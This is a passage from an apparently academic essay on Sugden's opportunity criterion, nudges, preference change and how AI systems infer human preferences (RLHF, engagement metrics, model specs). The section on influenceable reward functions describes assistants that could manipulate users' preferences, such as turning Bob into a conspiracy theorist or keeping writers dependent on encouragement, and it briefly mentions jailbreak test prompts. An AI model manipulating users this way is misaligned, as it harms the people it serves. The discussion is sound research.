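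Sugden thinks such cases are exceptional. The Philippine experiments partly support him, because most clients turned the restrictions down, but the 28% or 42% who accepted them are too many to set aside. Sugden has since called his doubts about how many people recognise their own self-control problems "perhaps too casual", and he allows that his criterion may need amending for such people. The default rate is a reason not to amend it by enforcing every promise people make to themselves.

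### Nudges and hidden prices

The opportunity view is neutral about nudges that only change the order of the dishes. A customer who wants help resisting cake can look for a cafeteria that puts fruit first, just as a saver can look for a bank that offers locked accounts.

Some displays take options away in practice. Dold and Lewis (2023), in *A neglected topos in behavioural normative economics*, quote Sugden's definition of an opportunity as something that a person "has the power to bring about, if he so chooses". A customer who wants an apple but doesn't know there are apples behind a tall cake stand lacks that power, while one who sees both and feels drawn to the cake still has it. An observer can therefore object to the stand without knowing which dish is better for anyone.

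Sellers who obscure their prices raise the same issue. An electricity supplier with a complicated tariff may offer the cheapest contract, at £570 a year, when another contract costs £600. Sugden's formal criterion counts the £570 contract as open to a household even if nobody there can work out that it is cheaper, so a market full of confusing tariffs can satisfy the criterion. But by his definition of an opportunity, a household that can't tell which contract is cheapest lacks the opportunity to buy the cheapest one, because it couldn't carry out a decision to do so.

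Confusing prices also weaken Sugden's case for competition. A trader who sells coffee at £4.50 a bag takes Ben's business from one who charges £5 only if Ben notices the difference. If one quotes a price per bag and the other a price per cup plus delivery, Ben may stay where he is, and neither trader gains much by charging less. A regulator who makes both quote a price per kilogram needs to assume only that people welcome more money, as Sugden already does, and doesn't need to know how much coffee Ben should drink.

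Extra options can obscure existing ones, which Dold and Lewis call obfuscation. If a supplier adds 40 tariffs, a household that could once have found the £570 contract in a minute may need a whole evening. It has more contracts to choose from, but if search time counts as part of an option, it has lost the option of getting a £570 contract after a minute's search.

This argument covers only facts that buyers want to know and can't easily find, so it doesn't apply to a shop that puts clearly priced sweets beside the till. Sugden bought his chilled drink in similar circumstances and was glad to have been free to buy it.

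### Learning what one likes

Christian Schubert, another economist, thinks Sugden treats preferences as given. In *Opportunity and Preference Learning* (2015), he argues that the responsible person is an unconvincing role model because she rejects every kind of self-constraint, however unsure she is of what she will want. People develop their preferences partly by choosing. In Schubert's view, they may want to limit their later choices to protect that development, for example from strong but passing emotions. He would judge institutions by whether they let people try out and learn new preferences, rather than by whether they let people satisfy the ones they already have.

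In a reply to Schubert, Sugden says that a responsible agent can develop too. If she decides to cultivate a taste for opera, her later preferences will reflect that decision. He also doubts that people who want to restrict themselves are usually thinking about learning. A smoker who wants someone to stop him is more likely to be thinking of lung disease than of new tastes he might acquire. For their weekly shopping, most people would rather go to a supermarket that stocks what they normally buy than to a niche shop with a few obscure products they have never tried.

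Schubert and Sugden also disagree about whether people can have too many options. Schubert cites an experiment by Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper, in which shoppers offered 24 jams at a tasting booth were less likely to buy one than shoppers offered six. Sugden replies that later research has not replicated this result, and that Walmart and Amazon have thrived by offering enormous ranges. Their success shows that a large range doesn't drive most customers away, though customers may cope by ignoring most of the options.

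Sugden's supermarket is a favourable example because groceries are cheap to try. *Preference Discovery* (2018) presents a theory in which people have to learn their tastes from experience, and trying something new means giving up something else. Suppose that a diner's usual lunch is worth 5 to her, while a new dish has a 30% chance of being worth 8 and a 70% chance of being worth 2. Her first taste of the dish is worth 3.8 on average, which is 1.2 less than her usual lunch. If she likes it, she gains 3 at every later lunch, so before she tries it, her expected gain is 0.9 per later lunch. With two later lunches to come, the expected gain is 1.8, and the dish is worth trying. It isn't worth trying if there is only one later lunch, or if there are two but she is impatient and gives them half their weight.

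The theory predicts that people are less likely to discover their tastes if they are impatient, cautious about risk or poor, or if the goods are rare, expensive or available only in large quantities. Sugden points out that under his criterion people can try anything if they are willing to pay what it costs to supply. But someone who can't afford to experiment may never find out that she would have loved a good, and no one could infer it from her choices. A seller who hands out free samples can influence which tastes she acquires.

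### How people choose

Malte Dold and several co-authors think Sugden neglects how people arrive at their choices. In *The limits of opportunity-only*, Dold and Rizzo (2021) stress the abilities people need to choose among a set of options. Dold and Lewis build on the economist Amartya Sen's distinction between opportunity freedom, which is the availability of options a person can really achieve, and process freedom, which is her capacity to control how she chooses.

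A person can have one without the other. In an example that Dold and Lewis take from Sen, someone wants to speak for herself in a group decision, although she knows somebody else would put her case better. Conversely, a cafeteria customer may take whatever food is in front and enjoy it. Dold and Lewis would say he has hardly had process freedom, because he never considered what he wanted.

Process freedom depends on what Dold and Lewis call agentic capabilities. A person needs to be able to reflect on her preferences, imagine what she could do with an option, and judge whether it fits her broader goals. They want governments to reduce "sludge", meaning excessive or badly presented information that makes choosing harder, and to offer "boosts", which improve people's ability to decide for themselves. The practice questions on compound interest would count as a boost, and a government can offer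 them without deciding how much anyone should save. But a lesson can influence people without teaching them much, as the inspirational stories about investing did.

Sugden agrees that most people want to feel competent and in control, but he doesn't think they have to examine their preferences to be autonomous. He sees no reason to think he lacks autonomy because ordinary human psychology governs his choices, and asks what else could govern them. He thinks the customer who takes the cake because it is in front can be as autonomous as one who thinks it over.

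Each side says that ordinary people would accept its standard as a description of their own interests. Dold and Lewis add that a larger menu reduces a person's agency, in the relevant sense, only if she thinks it does. They cite experiments in which people valued control over their choices independently of the results. These experiments are good evidence that people like to decide for themselves, but weaker evidence that they want to reflect first.

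Sugden concedes that he had not considered cases such as a new hypermarket that changes its customers' tastes, which then spread to neighbours who never shop there. The neighbours' sense of agency could suffer even though they made no choice that led to the change and still have the options they had before.

### Policies that change tastes

Governments can change the tastes of a whole population. Mattauch, Hepburn and colleagues point out in *The economics of climate change with endogenous preferences* that campaigns against smoking and drink-driving succeeded partly because people's preferences changed. "Endogenous" here means that policy can affect preferences. Economists usually treat preferences as fixed. VoxEU's *For climate economics, preferences can and should be treated as endogenous* explains that, under this assumption, a policy that reduces meat-eating looks costly if people have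 a strong taste for meat.

Suppose a beef burger and a bean burger each cost £4, and a diner values them at £7 and £5. He eats beef and gains £3. A carbon tax then raises the price of beef to £7, so he switches to beans and gains only £1. After a year of this, he values the bean burger at £6.50 and the beef burger at £5. Ignoring the climate and the use of the revenue, the tax costs him £2 a meal by his old tastes. By his new tastes, it benefits him by £1.50 a meal, because he gains £2.50 from each bean burger and would have gained only £1 from the untaxed beef burger he used to eat.

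Methods designed for small nudges are not much help here. A cafeteria director can ask what her customers would choose with full attention and complete information. But this diner may be attentive and well informed both before and after the tax, in which case preference purification has no error to remove. Bernheim and Rangel's method would treat both sets of choices as valid and put the effect on him between a loss of £2 and a gain of £1.50. The government also has to predict the new tastes before it acts, whereas the director can try one display on Monday and another on Tuesday.

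Smoking is an easier case than beef because many smokers want to quit while they still smoke, so their preferences before and after quitting can both support a policy that helps them quit. The history of smoking shows that tastes can change on a large scale, but it is less useful for judging the case of a diner who was content with beef and is now content with beans.

The opportunity view avoids choosing between his old and new tastes, but it still needs a way to compare different sets of options. The tax removes the option of buying beef at £4. Unchecked warming would remove other options, such as living in a coastal town that would flood. Neither set of options contains the other, so someone has to judge which loss is greater.

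### Assistants that change the goals they serve

An AI assistant can adapt its influence to one person and keep it up for years. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study assistants whose actions can change the very goals they are supposed to serve. Existing training methods usually assume that a person's reward function stays the same. Carroll and colleagues let it depend on her cognitive state, θ, which includes her preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects her evaluations. If the assistant takes action a in situation s, the probability of each possible next situation s′ and next cognitive state θ′ is

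T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a).

A person in state θ evaluates that step with the reward R_θ(s, a, s′). The assistant's action therefore affects both what happens to her and how she will judge what happens next.

In their main example, a system can either show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone at each step. Bob initially dislikes them and assigns −100 to a step in which he sees them. Seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who assigns +100 to such a step. If the system then leaves him alone, he returns to his original preferences. The table shows the totals over three steps, counting a step without conspiracy theories as 0.

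| Whose judgement counts | Show him conspiracy theories every time | Always leave him alone | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob as he was at the start | −300 | 0 | Leave him alone |
| Bob as he is at each step | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | 0 | Show him conspiracy theories |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | 300 | 0 | Show him conspiracy theories |

A system that maximises Bob's satisfaction as he experiences it will accept the initial −100 in exchange for later gains. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for a person with two possible cognitive states who can't return to the first once she has left it. If the average reward per step can be higher after the change than under any policy that avoids it, the best policy over a long enough period is to change her. For example, a gain of 2 per step will outweigh a one-off loss of 100 after 50 steps.

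Making the system short-sighted doesn't reliably solve the problem. It keeps the system from planning gradual persuasion, but a system that considers only the next step also ignores the long-term downsides of its influence, such as a user's loss of trust after too many misleading headlines.

Serving Bob's initial preferences has its own risk, because he may already be a conspiracy theorist when he first uses the system. The system will then keep him one, and draw him back if he loses interest. It can also change a person to satisfy his original goals. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet but needs encouragement to become one, and will hate the life once he has it. A system that serves the original Derek will make him a poet and keep him one, even though he later values each step of that life at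 −10.

Bob's later judgement might count even though the system produced it. Suppose the system instead gives him piano lessons, which he hates at first and later loves. The numbers could be the same, and many people would say the lessons did him good. Carroll and colleagues observe that retelling an example in this way can change which policy seems right, so the mathematical structure alone may not determine whose judgement to use. The observer needs a premise from outside the model, as Armstrong and Mindermann found for people's behaviour.

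Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives. One of them treats a single reward function as correct and evaluates everything by it, as an economist does with latent preferences. They list Evans and colleagues' work on correcting for biases as an example. Someone still has to choose the reward function. Another objective considers only policies that are at least as good as doing nothing in the judgement of every cognitive state the person could reach:

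EU_θ(policy) ≥ EU_θ(doing nothing) for every θ,

where EU_θ is the total reward that she would expect in state θ. Like P*, this test supports a change only when all the conflicting judgements allow it, and it can be just as unhelpful. For Bob, only doing nothing passes. The piano lessons fail as well, because he hates them at the start. Carroll and colleagues conclude that every one of the eight objectives either risks unwanted influence or is too cautious to be practical.

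A system built on Sugden's approach would have no incentive to make Bob easier to satisfy, because it wouldn't measure his satisfaction. But if Bob can turn off the conspiracy theories whenever he likes, he keeps all his options, so the approach wouldn't protect him from a system that makes him not want to turn them off.

In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) propose directly governing technology's influence on what people want. They distinguish four layers of preference (immediate wants, practical goals, identity, and values) and argue that interaction with technology helps to form them. This influence doesn't have to involve persuasion. In one experiment they cite, automated agents in a social network encouraged particular pairs of people to cooperate, and cooperation rose across the network. Kanwal and Tran also note that asking people what they want can change their answers,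 so a system can't measure someone's preferences first and deal with its influence afterwards.

They want AI systems to influence people only in ways that keep their values coherent, grounded in knowledge and acceptable to them on reflection. They would also limit manipulation and require systems to leave people better able to act when the future is uncertain. Some of these conditions would not help Bob, since a committed conspiracy theorist can have coherent values and approve of them on reflection. The knowledge requirement is more useful, because an observer can compare Bob's beliefs with the evidence. But it doesn't settle whose judgement to use for Derek or for the diner who has come to prefer beans, because both could have their preferences without believing anything false.

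## What context does to AI systems trained on comparisons and clicks

Even an assistant that doesn't change people's tastes has to infer what they want from their behavior. Chatbot developers rely heavily on people's comparisons of answers, and social media companies rely on what people click. Both change with context, but the usual methods turn them into a single number for how much people want something.

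### One score for each answer

Chatbot developers use a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. An annotator, often a paid worker, sees a prompt with two possible answers and marks the better one. The developers use many of these comparisons to train a reward model, a program that gives any answer a score. They then adjust the chatbot so that its answers score highly.

To turn comparisons into scores, developers usually use the Bradley–Terry formula, which is the Boltzmann choice rule for two options. If r(a) and r(b) are the scores of two answers, the probability that an annotator prefers a is

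P(a over b) = exp(r(a)) / [exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b))].

Training finds the scores that make the annotators' choices most likely. If three annotators out of four prefer a, the best-fitting gap between the scores is ln 3, or about 1.1.

The formula doesn't account for who compares the answers, when they do it, or how the question is worded. It gives each answer one fixed score for a given prompt and treats the choice of the annotator who preferred b as random noise. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, points out that this assumes that all annotators share the same preferences. A three-to-one split could come from random noise, but it could also arise because a quarter of annotators firmly prefer b, or because every annotator prefers b when in a hurry. The formula gives a gap of 1.1 between the scores in all three cases.

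### Adding a third option

For a longer menu, the formula makes each option's probability proportional to the exponential of its score. Dividing one probability by another gives

P(x) / P(y) = exp(r(x) − r(y)).

The right-hand side contains only x and y, so a third option shouldn't change the odds between them. This property is called independence of irrelevant alternatives, and a decoy violates it. In Frederick and colleagues' first pair of gambles, the riskier one's 14% share implies a score gap of ln(14/86), or about −1.8. Adding the decoy doubled that share to 28%, leaving at most 72% for the safer gamble. The gap must then be at least ln(28/72), or about −0.9, so no fixed pair of scores fits both menus.

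The assumption can also fail without a decoy effect. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *RLHF and IIA*, imagine a program that guesses people's favourite pets. If "dog" and "cat" have equal scores, each has a predicted share of one half. Adding "feline" with the same score cuts the predicted share for "dog" to a third, although dog lovers have no reason to switch.

Xu and colleagues ran an experiment with two older language models. GPT-3.5 gave short answers to a question about the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, while GPT-4 gave more informative ones. The researchers trained a reward model on choices that favoured GPT-4 by a large majority. When each query contained one answer from GPT-4 and one from GPT-3.5, the reward model scored GPT-4's answers higher. But when each query contained three answers from GPT-4 and one from GPT-3.5, it scored GPT-3.5's answers higher.

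Suppose 70% of annotators want an informative answer and pick at random among the three on offer, while the other 30% pick the only short answer. Each informative answer wins about 23% of the time, so the short one gets the highest score. Developers can avoid this failure by showing annotators only two answers at a time, but pairs cause a different problem when the context is missing.

### A majority winner that comes second

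Suppose a chatbot can give a writer blunt (A), tactful (B) or flattering (C) feedback on an essay. In 60% of comparisons, people are thinking about improving the essay and rank the answers A, B, C. In the other 40%, they have just finished writing, want encouragement and rank the answers B, C, A. The developers record which answer people choose but not their state of mind.

| Pairing | People who choose the first answer | What the best-fitting scores predict |
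|---|---|---|
| A against B | 60% | 42% |
| A against C | 60% | 78% |
| B against C | 100% | 82% |

Blunt feedback (A) wins both its pairings by 60 to 40. But if all three pairings are equally common, the best-fitting scores are 0 for A, 0.31 for tactful feedback (B) and −1.24 for C, so a chatbot trained to maximise its score will give tactful feedback. B scores highest because it always beats C, which raises its average win rate to 70%, compared with 60% for A and 20% for C.

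Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that this happens generally. They use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects people's comparisons but is missing from the reward model's data. With unlimited data, and with every pair of options compared equally often, the fitted scores rank options by how often each beats the others on average. This ranking is equivalent to the Borda count, a voting method that gives candidates points for their places on each ballot.

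If people had compared only A and B, A would have scored 0.41 higher. Adding C, which nobody ranks first, reverses the result. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) reports a similar reversal in a simulation. With two options, the trained system almost always chose the majority's favourite, but when a third was added, it almost always chose the other of the original two. The paper recommends a voting method called a maximal lottery, which picks the option that beats every other one head-to-head, if such an option exists. This method chose the majority's favourite in both cases.

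The majority's favourite may not be the right choice, though. Suppose people value A at 10, B at 9 and C at 0 when they want to improve their essays, and at 0, 10 and 9 when they want encouragement. Then B is worth 9.4 on average and A only 6. But if the values are 10, 1 and 0 in the first state of mind and 1, 3 and 2 in the second, A is worth 6.4 on average and B only 1.8. People would make the same comparisons with either set of values. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method that uses only comparisons can always identify which option has the higher average value.

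In the paper's example, a chatbot advises students on applying to college. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for poorer students. Training on their comparisons leads the chatbot to mention the grant less often, which saves most users a little time but leaves poorer students without information they need. If the unrecorded influences were random noise of the same kind for every answer, the scores would still rank answers by their average value, but a student's income matters more for some answers than for others.

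Annotators could also exploit the method. If the 60% and the 40% were different people, those who prefer blunt feedback could pretend to like flattery more than tact. B would then win only 40% of its comparisons on average, and A would come first. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) concludes that every way of training on preferences amounts to a rule for collective decisions, which means that developers are choosing a voting system even when they think they are only fitting a formula.

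In the essay example, the unambiguous choice relation P* ranks B above C, because people prefer B in both states of mind, but it does not rank A against either. That is a fair description of the conflict, but the chatbot still has to give some feedback.

### Predicting a range of preferences

In 2023, Siththaranjan and colleagues tried giving each answer a range of possible scores instead of one. In one version, an answer has an average score μ and a spread σ, and

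P(a over b) = Φ[(μ(a) − μ(b)) / √(σ(a)² + σ(b)²)],

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A large spread indicates that something missing from the data affects how people judge the answer.

The researchers tested the idea on comparisons collected by the AI company Anthropic. Raters had picked the more helpful answer in half of the pairs and the less harmful one in the other half. The researchers gave the reward model these pairs without indicating which criterion the raters had used. They then gave it pairs of answers to "jailbreaks", prompts designed to trick a chatbot into helping with something harmful. The last two rows of the table show a version that assigns probabilities to a fixed set of scores.

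| Reward model | Comparisons used for training | Preferred the harmful answer | Agreed with raters on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One score | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| One score | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| One score | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Range of scores, using the average | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Range of scores, using the lowest 1% | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Predicting a range of scores for each answer helped only when the researchers judged the answer by the bottom of its range. Answers that were helpful but harmful then scored badly, because some comparisons counted heavily against them. The experiment tested reward models, not finished chatbots, and choosing this cautious rule is a value judgement. The rule suits requests for dangerous instructions, but it would also penalise a joke that some people love and others dislike.

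Comparisons alone can't fully determine the spreads, for much the same reason that they couldn't determine the true value of a mug. Doubling every μ and every σ leaves all the predicted choices unchanged. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) therefore adds labels that show whether each answer exceeds each of two fixed levels of quality.

Other researchers have tried to recover the missing context. *MiCRo* (2025) assumes several hidden groups of annotators, each with its own Bradley–Terry scores, and weights the groups according to the prompt. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) infers a new person's reward function from a few of their comparisons. Either approach could help the college chatbot, since a student's questions or earlier choices may show whether a grant matters to her.

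Hudson, Charlin and Frejinger (2026), in *Contextual Preference Distribution Learning*, predict a separate distribution of preferences for each context. Their example is a ride-hailing company whose drivers don't always take the recommended route. Their model learns from each road's features and the share of drivers who use it, then predicts how drivers' preferences are likely to vary on roads it has not seen. The company can then allow for this variation when it assigns drivers to passengers.

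In simulations, the method reduced the squared gap between expected and actual trip costs by a factor of 1.6 to 25 compared with other methods that allow for risk. Hudson and colleagues generated all the data from features available to the program. The test therefore shows that the program can learn how known features affect choices, but a real company might not have recorded the feature that matters. The company also only needs to predict what drivers will do, whereas an assistant has to decide which of a person's conflicting choices to serve.

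### Annotators who contradict themselves

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, question whether annotators always have a preference to report. In one dataset, an annotator saw the same exchange of greetings between a user and a chatbot three times and rated it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. The researchers found 44 cases in which someone rated identical material at least 15 points apart. They classified 25 of these as "non-attitudes", meaning the annotator had no real opinion but had to enter a number.

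They also looked at ratings of how harmful various prompts were. One annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls, and 0 to nearly the same request in different technical language. When prompts had equivalent meanings, 16.7% of the pairs of ratings differed by more than 30 points. This part of the study used only seven pairs of prompts and 100 annotators, but rounding is unlikely to explain differences that large.

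Annotators who contradicted themselves more often gave lower harm ratings, by about 13 points on average. Removing them changed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as evidence that inconsistency biases the data instead of cancelling out. But an annotator who rates nearly everything at 95 has little room to be inconsistent, so the scale may explain part of the link. Harsh ratings also aren't necessarily correct just because they are consistent. The researchers leave open whether removing or down-weighting the inconsistent annotators would improve a reward model.

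Whether developers may remove inconsistent annotators also depends on what the annotations are for. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes three roles for annotators: extending the designers' own judgement, providing evidence about some fact, and exercising authority on behalf of the public. Unreliable annotators are good candidates for removal if their role is to provide evidence, but if they have authority, removing them for inconsistency resembles taking the vote away from people who change their minds.

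### Clicks driven by impulse

Clicks can mislead a system about what users want, even though they seem more natural than ratings because nobody asks for them. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) compare a website that learns from clicks to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of crisps. The host might refill the bowl, thinking the guest loves crisps, while the guest hopes somebody will take it away.

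In a model by Kleinberg and colleagues, impulse and reflection both affect how long a user keeps scrolling. Each item is worth v on average to her reflective side, and the time it takes would be worth W elsewhere. After each item, her reflective side wants to continue with probability q, so it wants 1/(1 − q) items on average. Each item also has a "moreishness" p, the probability that it triggers an impulse to see one more. After her reflective side wants to stop, impulse keeps her scrolling for another p/(1 − p) items on average. She gets no value from these items and loses W on each.

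If she visits at all, the average length of her session T and her average benefit S are

T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

S = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

She visits only if S is not negative. The table shows some results with v = 2 and W = 1.

| Feed | q | p | Items viewed (T) | Benefit (S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.80 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Holds her interest for longer | 0.89 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| More moreish | 0.80 | 0.80 | 9 | 1 |
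| Still more moreish | 0.80 | 0.83 | 10 | 0 |

An engineer who sees the average session grow from five items to nine can't tell whether the user's benefit has risen to 9 or fallen to 1. If he keeps increasing the feed's moreishness, sessions will get longer until the user's benefit reaches zero, and then she will abruptly stop visiting. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness varies, the level that maximises engagement always leaves the user with no benefit.

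Moreish content isn't always bad, since some of it is also more enjoyable on reflection. If v rises from 2 to 2 + p as the feed becomes more moreish, the user's benefit grows to about 6.5 when p is 0.55, then declines. Engagement is a useful guide to the user's benefit only until p reaches that point, after which it is misleading.

The problem arises even though the model assumes that the company wants only to make users happy. It does depend on a judgement about whose happiness counts. Kleinberg and colleagues say openly that they treat the reflective side's preferences as the person's actual ones. Evans and colleagues likewise gave priority to what someone wanted while planning lunch. Sugden's responsible agent, who regards both her plans and her impulses as her own, might not agree that her last four videos were worth nothing.

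### What Twitter users said they wanted

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compares clicks with what users say. In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 American users of Twitter, now called X. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking algorithm would have shown each person. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. They mixed the two sets and asked about every tweet, including whether the person wanted to see tweets like it.

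The table shows the effect of the ranking algorithm compared with the chronological feed, in standard deviations. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

| Measure | Effect of ranking |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed in political tweets | +0.75 |
| Hostility towards the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other political side | −0.17 |
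| Reader wants tweets like this, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants tweets like this, political tweets | −0.18 |

Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site. When asked, though, users said they liked the tweets it selected only slightly more overall than those in the chronological feed, and liked its political tweets less. Both feeds depended heavily on the accounts people followed, so their choice of accounts can't easily explain the difference.

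The participants were younger than Twitter users generally and more likely to be Democrats, and the study covered a single point in time on a site that has since changed. More recently, *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared the values expressed in the feeds of 715 American users with the values those users said they held. It attributes the mismatch to tensions in what people engage with.

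A company might respond by ranking posts according to what users say they want. Milli and colleagues simulated this by choosing the ten tweets that each person had rated highest from the 20 or so collected. The new feed was less angry and less partisan, mostly because it had fewer tweets from the other political side and fewer that were hostile to the reader's own side. Tweets attacking the other side remained about as common. Users seemed to want some of the division even when surveyed, so impulsive clicking wasn't its only cause. With a larger pool to choose from, they might have picked more civil tweets from their opponents.

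Stated preferences depend on context too. Rating 20 tweets in a row is very different from scrolling on a bus. Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues (2025), in *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment*, cite evidence that people show different preferences while talking to chatbots than they gave in a survey beforehand. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) describes earlier experiments on "choice blindness", in which researchers secretly switched people's answers to moral and political questions. People noticed only a third to a half of the switches as they happened, and some then defended the opposite of what they had said.

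Surveys still have one advantage over clicks because companies can use them to ask directly about what matters. A user might click on an angry tweet out of interest, disgust or a wish to argue. If she clicks on gardening videos and says she wants more of them, a company has good reason to show her more, but if her clicks and answers disagree, it needs a reason to trust one over the other. Bernheim's test would discount a click on a misleading headline because the user misunderstood what she was getting. Many people who click on angry tweets understand them, so the test gives no such reason to discount those clicks.

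### Letting the preference vary with the context

Instead of a single score, an assistant could learn a different one for each context. Li and Zhao's model of online shoppers does this. A seller's score has three parts: its price and reputation, with weights that depend on the other sellers; how it compares with those sellers; and its position on the page. The model predicted shoppers' choices better than the earlier models they tested.

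A shop that wanted to serve its customers could reasonably ignore the third part, since being at the top of a page doesn't make a seller better. The first part is harder to deal with because the weights on price and reputation change with the market, and the model has no other weights to use as a standard. It can predict that a customer will choose different sellers in different markets, but it can't determine which choice is better for her.

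In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues think context-specific scores can work well for limited tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people usually know how to trade cost against quality. Developers could learn a separate score for each value and let the user choose a mode that sets the weights. A writer could then resolve the conflict between bluntness and tact herself, by selecting "improve my essay" for blunt feedback or "encourage me" for tactful feedback.

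If she doesn't select a mode, the assistant needs a rule for choosing the context. It might use her current state or the state she will be in when she has to live with the result. These can favor different choices, as they did for workers who ordered next week's snack while hungry. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also warn that a system rewarded according to context may have an incentive to change the context. If encouragement is easier to provide than useful criticism, an essay assistant could score better by keeping writers in need of encouragement.

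Context-specific scores are therefore most useful when the context is a fact about the person's situation that the assistant can't change, such as her income. They offer little help to the cafeteria director, because she sets the context herself.

### Norms for an assistant

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that developers of general-purpose assistants should stop trying to match a person's preferences and aim instead at a shared idea of what a good assistant does. A good assistant doesn't pretend to be certain about what someone wants, or assume that her preferences in one context apply in another. When options are hard to compare, it helps her make an informed choice without declaring one best. It respects her deeper values as well as her immediate requests, and lets those values develop without manipulating them. It may also refuse requests that would harm other people.

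They point out that developers already do something like this. Annotators usually judge whether an answer is helpful, harmless or true, not whether they would personally enjoy it. These judgements set standards for how an assistant should behave. The assistant still has to learn what each user wants, but it can follow these standards when it can't find out.

An assistant with such standards could tell the woman with the mug that people often ask more for things they own, and leave the decision to her. But annotators may not agree about the norms. Ghafouri and colleagues note that one person may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third practical. Consistency checks won't reveal this disagreement, since each annotator can apply their own meaning consistently.

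Rodemann and colleagues would rely more on explicit principles because they think people are better at stating rational principles than at following them. Anyone can read and criticise a written principle, but it may be too general to settle a particular case. "Respect the user's values" doesn't tell an assistant whether to order cake for Joe, who values both his health and occasional spontaneity. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that society will have to decide collectively what a good assistant does, so their proposal replaces a problem of inference with a partly political one.

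### Richer models of value

Developers could also keep trying to model what a person wants, but allow for conflict among those wants. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list several ways to do this. An assistant can record separate scores for different values, such as taste and health, or a range of scores instead of one number. It can also leave some options unranked. More ambitiously, it could learn the concepts people use to evaluate things, such as "cruel" or "tasteful", and model how they combine these concepts into a preference when they have to choose.

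A model like this would describe Joe better than a single score does. It could represent that cake is tastier, that fruit is healthier, and that he has no settled way of weighing taste against health. An assistant could then stop looking for a hidden rate at which he trades one for the other. It could also apply what it knows to unfamiliar dishes by working out how tasty and healthy they are.

The extra detail makes the model harder to learn. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem shows that many explanations already fit the same behaviour, and allowing several values with changing weights adds more. If Sugden is right, Joe's concerns may also vary with context as much as his choices do. An assistant that has to act without asking must also weigh taste against health somehow, even if its model leaves them unranked.

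### Instructions as evidence of what people value

OpenAI takes a more practical approach in its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave, which it revised in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that more capable models need to understand people's intentions and values so that they can use good judgement when instructions don't cover a situation. Within limits that OpenAI sets, its models should serve what people value, and should treat instructions as ordinarily the clearest signal of that.

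There is a good case for this, because an instruction is a deliberate message to the assistant, whereas a click is usually a by-product of doing something else. The user can also see how the assistant interpreted the instruction and correct any misunderstanding. A writer who asks for blunt feedback should get it, even if most people would prefer tact. The word "ordinarily" leaves room for cases where following the instruction literally would defeat its purpose.

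The new Spec also has a subsection called "consider context carefully". Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes it as guidance on using conversations, memories and other evidence to understand what people intend and prefer. An assistant that remembers a user's nut allergy can reasonably apply it to a request for biscuit recipes, but the fact that she ordered fruit last week is weaker evidence of what she wants for lunch today.

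But people's instructions depend on context too. Suppose Joe tells his assistant on Sunday, in front of the mirror, to order him fruit all week. On Tuesday, at the counter, he tells it to get the cake. Under the Spec's chain of command for conflicting instructions, OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the work within both. This helps when Joe and a developer disagree, but it helps less when Joe's own instructions conflict, since both come from the same user.

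Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, calls the earlier version a solid document and thinks most of the line edits are improvements. His main criticism is that in many of the new examples, several considerations support the same answer, so the examples don't show what a model should do when considerations conflict. The example of Joe's lunch involves such a conflict.

The assistant could ask Joe on Sunday what it should do if he later changes his mind. His answer wouldn't prove that his Sunday judgement is better, for the reason Bernheim and Rangel gave about advance choices. But he may still want to be held to it, as the bank clients who locked up their savings did. If the assistant then refuses to order the cake, it will be following a rule that Joe chose and knows how to change.

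## AI systems that widen human options without inferring goals

Joe's assistant has to choose between his Sunday instruction and his Tuesday one because its job is to serve what he wants. Some computer scientists would instead have it increase what Joe can do, whatever he turns out to want. A robot that clears boxes from a corridor makes it easier to reach every room at the far end, so it doesn't need to know which room someone is heading for. The idea resembles Sugden's standard of opportunity, but these researchers developed it from information theory and robotics and don't compare it with his.

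### Control measured in bits

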